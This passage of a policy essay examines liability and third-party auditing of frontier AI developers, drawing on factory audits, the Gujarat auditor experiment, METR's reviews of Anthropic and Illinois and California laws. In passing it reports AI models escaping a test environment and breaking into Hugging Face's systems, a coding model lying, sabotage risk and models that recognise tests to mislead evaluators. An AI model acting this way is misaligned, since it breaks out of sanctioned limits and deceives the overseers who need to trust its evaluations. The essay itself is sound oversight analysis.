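Yves Rocher's workers knew who had dismissed them, and a labour inspector had recorded why. A victim of an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attacker used. The developer's logs might show that its model was used, but the victim would have to identify the developer before a court could order it to disclose the logs.

The victims would then have to show that the attack would not have succeeded without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group trying to make a nerve agent has a 20% chance of success with textbooks and web searches, and a 30% chance with a model's help. If it succeeds with the model, the probability that the model made the difference is (30 − 20)/30, or about 33%. An American civil claimant generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the victims would lose even though the model raised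 the group's chance of success by half. They would win only if the model had more than doubled that chance, to above 40%.

A possible middle way in French law is to compensate people for a lost chance of avoiding harm. Yves Rocher proposed this as a fallback, hoping to pay less, but the court accepted that the company's failure had caused the whole loss. In the nerve agent example, lost-chance compensation would let the victims recover a third of their losses instead of nothing.

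Either way, the numbers would probably come from experiments comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. Developers run many of these experiments themselves, so the defendant may hold the most important evidence.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected cost is only $100 million. If it could halve the risk by spending $300 million a year, that would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so on financial grounds alone it would not spend the money.

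The limits of civil liability matter most for the harms that worry people most, such as a pandemic, which might leave no working court or solvent company. They matter less for smaller disasters. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage, which the largest developers could pay.

Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer's conduct could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. The developer would pay for some of the risk in advance. But this works only if smaller accidents reveal the danger and juries can estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen.

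Governments could also require AI developers to carry insurance. American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, contribute to a shared fund. The same arrangement for AI developers would make more money available to victims and give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But there have been too few catastrophes for insurers to calculate a price from past losses, so they would need to examine each developer's models and safeguards, or pay someone else to do so.

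## When does third-party verification work?

In third-party verification, someone outside a company checks its claims, with access to evidence the public does not see. It has failed badly in industries where companies hire their own auditors. An experiment in India changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and their reports became much more honest. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028 but lets them hire the auditor. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would have the state assign evaluators instead.

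### Three disasters after an audit

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour standard that covers fire safety as well as pay, working hours and child labour. A local subcontractor had done the inspection. Many workers died because they could not get out through the barred windows or the exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the auditor's job included checking whether people could escape a fire. RINA has denied responsibility.

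Seven months later the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people. At least two of the clothing factories inside had been audited, one by TÜV Rheinland under a European labour scheme and another by Bureau Veritas for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. The auditors were assigned to check working conditions, not the structure of the building, to which the owner had illegally added floors, so even an accurate audit could have missed the danger. Loblaw, a customer, had arranged its own audit, so taking the choice of auditor away from the factory would not have been enough to reveal the danger.

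In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale had hired the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to assess the dam, and TÜV SÜD had declared it stable in 2018. This audit did address the right question, whether the dam was stable, but the engineers had calculated a safety factor (the strength of the dam divided by the strength it needed) of 1.09, below the usual minimum of 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had replaced an earlier consultancy that insisted on 1.3, and TÜV SÜD's engineers wrote emails about the pressure to sign. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

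A more careful inspection might have saved lives in Karachi, and one with a wider scope might have saved lives at Rana Plaza. Neither change would have helped much at Brumadinho, because the engineers already had the worrying number and their client wanted them to sign off.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix that conflict of interest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

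Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly picked 233 for a new system, leaving 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so no factory could reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check.
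- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report. Even if auditors passed every compliant factory, only 41 of every 93 factories with a clean report (44%) were actually within the limit, compared with 41% of all factories.

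Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

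The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because factories got them all at once. The central pool also paid auditors more than many factories had, and a very low fee may not cover real measurements. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment. The biggest difference for AI is that an engineer can repeat a smokestack reading in an afternoon, whereas two competent teams may disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

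### What makes factory auditors find more

Who pays the auditor matters in labour audits too. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 factory audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

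These are correlations, and nobody repeated the inspections to see which auditors were right. Still, the finding about repeat visits is a concern for AI, where a handful of organisations know the leading developers well and may review the same company several times a year. Familiarity helps reviewers understand a complicated company, but it may also make them more lenient.

### Smelters, and audits of reports

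The American conflict minerals rule produced two kinds of audit, one of which checks where smelters buy their ore. The evidence on whether these smelter audits reduced violence is mixed.

A smelter audit can be no more reliable than the records that arrive with the ore. Much of the ore from Congo and its neighbours comes in bags with tags that are supposed to identify the mine. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that traders had used the main tagging scheme, ITSCI, to pass off smuggled minerals as clean. ITSCI rejected the findings. If Global Witness was right, an auditor at the smelter could have checked every tag and still approved minerals from a mine under an armed group's control.

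The rule also provides for audits of companies' own reports. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence according to a recognised framework and whether it did what it described. The auditor does not have to find out whether the minerals paid for anyone's weapons. Companies could avoid the audit by not calling their products "DRC conflict free", so almost none of them bought one.

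### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes an auditing system for AI designed to avoid many of these failures. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information.

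An audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and internal-only models. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component and drawing conclusions about the rest. The audits at Rana Plaza left a similar gap, because a workshop can pass inspection even if the building that houses it is close to collapse.

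They also want every audit to state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a broader look at the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
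| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, even the best current reviews of AI companies could not rule out a developer deliberately deceiving the reviewer. They are still useful, because most errors in a safety report are probably not elaborate frauds. But a politician who hears that a model "passed an audit" may assume the audit provided something close to AAL-4 assurance.

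An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer changed the model. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident.

The proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspections suggest that this oversight is necessary. In about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

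The proposal is least definite about who should pay auditors. It calls for disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. But it only recommends urgently exploring payment by someone other than the developer, although the Gujarat experiment suggests this may be among the most important parts. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, which gives them relevant expertise but also an interest in expanding this kind of work.

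*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) had earlier explored a more modest check, in which the reviewer would assess only whether a developer was following its own safety framework. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what they see and how much is published. It also acknowledges drawbacks, including security risks and damage to the developer's reputation.

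A compliance review would work well for a promise with a number in it. A reviewer could easily have established that xAI's coding model lied more often than the company's framework allowed, and could have raised this before the release. But a reviewer could do little to check a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Compliance reviews could even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, unless reviewers also reported which promises were too vague to check.

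### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reports on Anthropic are the most informative test of outside review so far. METR depends mainly on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models.

METR's access varied from one review to the next. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR saw an unredacted copy and other internal material, and thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

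The February report on automated AI research was harder to check because it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR through other projects, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but METR did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate.

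In its May review, METR rejected the argument Anthropic had made in that report. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and badly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

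In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, understated how much AI was already accelerating the company's research. Both that conclusion and METR's own estimate of the speed-up drew on internal data that no journalist or customer could have obtained.

METR's review was considerably better than self-assessment because METR saw unpublished evidence, disagreed with Anthropic on an important point and said so publicly. The factory auditors in Karachi and the engineers at Brumadinho did nothing like this. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because no law required it to give METR access.

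But readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is reasonable if METR is competent and independent, but no official body checks whether it is. METR also had no power to make Anthropic correct the August report, and its criticism in May had not prevented another disagreement about the same subject six months later.

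A company that expected a much worse verdict could have refused to take part, so the developers that most need a review are the least likely to volunteer for one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, through the same kind of connection customers use, so they learn little about how a developer supervises the AI agents working on its own systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Governments already put inspectors on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

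There have been two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

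The second visit shows that evaluators can be "embedded" and still be limited in what they can check. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues propose terms to strengthen such promises. Evaluators should see what an employee doing the same work would see, and the developer should explain any refusal. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction was material to the conclusions.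 Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to the government.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Auditors will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, a stronger right than METR had.

*SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe its methods, evidence and any conflicts of interest. The state can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary within 30 days of the developer receiving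 the report.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. That would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the rule presumably doesn't cover audit fees, since auditors have to be paid. The developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, as Vale could with TÜV SÜD.

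The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards, but AI auditors have hardly any, so the first few audits may define what is acceptable. If those audits are lenient, later auditors can cite them as precedent. Breaches can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins.

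### California's voluntary audits

California has come close to requiring audits several times. One version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement from that bill, and also from bills on chatbots and AI in healthcare.

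In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer that chooses to use one may pay it market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. This bans the most direct way to buy a favorable result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

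Developers may want an audit because, in a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which careful developers can show a jury. This also creates demand for lenient audits, since only a clean report helps a developer in court. Whether audits are rigorous will depend largely on whether the state removes weak auditors from its list.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody can sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. The enacted version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after finishing the audit and stopped them from auditing a company that had employed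 them in the previous year. Under the enacted version, an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there days later, unless the law's general ban on conflicting interests prevents it.

These deadlines are slow for AI, and the Governor of California issued an executive order telling agencies to implement both laws faster. The order also convened the experts who advised on the state's November report, which recommended compulsory independent testing.

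### AB 1 and the push for compulsory review

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a bill that would turn much of that recommendation into law. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require independent oversight of large developers by state-assigned evaluators working inside the companies. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

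Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's online summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), argues that the public should not have to depend on companies' willingness to share information. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

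Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author of the bill and that the state's attorney general is co-sponsoring it. Some OpenAI employees have also said they support it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, provided legislators fix its technical problems. But it is not yet law, and the session does not start in earnest until 4 January 2027, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

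Anthropic has also moved towards compulsory review. In 2024 it wanted outside testing to develop gradually. By June 2026 Dario Amodei was comparing frontier models to aeroplanes and calling for governments to block the release of models that failed testing. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, evaluators would read an unredacted risk report and publish a review, which would also judge whether the redactions were appropriate. The proposal suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent. A draft federal bill published the same month would make large developers hire a government-licensed auditor twice a year.

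### How the designs compare

The table scores each design from 0 (the company is in control or the safeguard is missing) to 2 (the safeguard is strong). The scores are rough judgements, and a high score in one column does not make up for a 0 in another.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who checks the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
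| Factory certificate, as at Ali Enterprises | Factory (0) | Factory (0) | The site during a visit, and records (1) | An accreditation body (1) | A certificate (0) |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment (2) | Central pool (2) | Pollution, measured directly (2) | Engineers who repeat some readings (2) | Nothing; reports go to the regulator (0) |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which can decline a review (0) | Mainly donors (2) | Internal data that Anthropic agrees to share (1) | No official body (0) | The review, with redactions (1) |
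| Illinois | Developer (0) | Developer, with limits on financial ties (1) | All materials reasonably necessary (2) | The state can read the report, but nobody repeats the work (1) | A high-level summary (1) |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit (0) | Developer, whatever the result (1) | Mostly what the developer agrees to show (0) | State agency, which can remove auditors (2) | The auditor's details, but not necessarily its findings (0) |
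| California, AB 1 (proposed) | State (2) | Not specified in the summary | Evidence inside the company (2) | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposed) | Developer, with rules against shopping around (1) | Developer for now (1) | Deep access that grows with the level of assurance (2) | An "auditor of auditors" (2) | A summary or redacted report (1) |

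Illinois law gives auditors the strongest right of access of any law so far, but it lets developers choose their own auditors, as the mining company did at Brumadinho. The state could fix this fairly easily by collecting the audit fee from developers and assigning the auditor itself. AB 1 would be a better starting point, though much depends on who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings.

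Publishing audit reports matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where a regulator read the reports and could close a factory. AI regulators still have few staff and little power to act on a bad audit.

### Too few auditors

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce have called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They argue that it lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says lawmakers are "still learning about the job".

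The shortage is real, and it weakens the most important lesson from Gujarat, because random assignment works when there are many auditors. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model, each developer will soon meet all of them, and an evaluator that wants good relations has less reason to be blunt. But lawmakers can reduce the shortage by requiring audits, since few people will train for a job that nobody has to pay for. The industry's argument therefore supports phasing in audits, as Illinois is doing, more than it supports leaving them voluntary.

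Back-checks are possible even with few auditors. Suppose an auditor reports on ten tests of a model and gets three of them badly wrong. If a government institute repeats two of the tests, chosen at random, it has a 53% chance of catching at least one of the errors. Repeating four raises that to 83%. The institute would need enough computing power and access to the same version of the model. It could not repeat an interview or a judgement about a company's culture this way.

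### Security and capture

Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets, or that a foreign government will steal them from an auditor's computers. This is a serious objection to sending copies of a model to several small organisations, but a weaker one to having evaluators work in the developer's offices, where the company can control what they take away. On-site evaluators will also overhear things unrelated to their work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, keeping them physically apart from other operations and restricting which jobs they take afterwards. Developers already share sensitive material with financial auditors and with specialists hired to break into their systems.

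Some of the secrecy protects companies from embarrassment and lawsuits. An evaluator might find evidence that a court could later order it to disclose. Agreeing in advance on rules for redaction and publication can reduce that risk, but eliminating it would make the evaluator useless.

Auditors can come to share the interests of the companies they check, a problem known as capture, no matter who pays them. People who can assess frontier models often come from the developers, and many could earn more by going back. State officials face the same temptation. Waiting periods, rotation and back-checks help, although rotation loses knowledge that took months to build. With so few experts, a long waiting period before auditors can work for developers could also discourage people from becoming auditors.

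### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if people take more risks because of it. A buyer might have asked Ali Enterprises harder questions if the company had not had a certificate, and a hospital or a ministry may likewise ask fewer questions about an AI model that comes with a clean report.

An audit is most misleading when the auditor answers a narrower question than the reader thinks. An Illinois auditor could honestly find that a developer had followed its framework, even if that framework allowed the release of a model that gave real help to terrorists. A model that recognises a test can mislead outside testers as well as the developer.

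It would help if the first page of an audit's public summary stated what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, which version of the model the findings apply to and when they expire. Readers would then know, for example, that "no significant problems found" came from three weeks with one company's monitoring system, not from examining everything the developer does. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and evidence in the full report, but the public summary need only be "high-level", and the developer publishes it.
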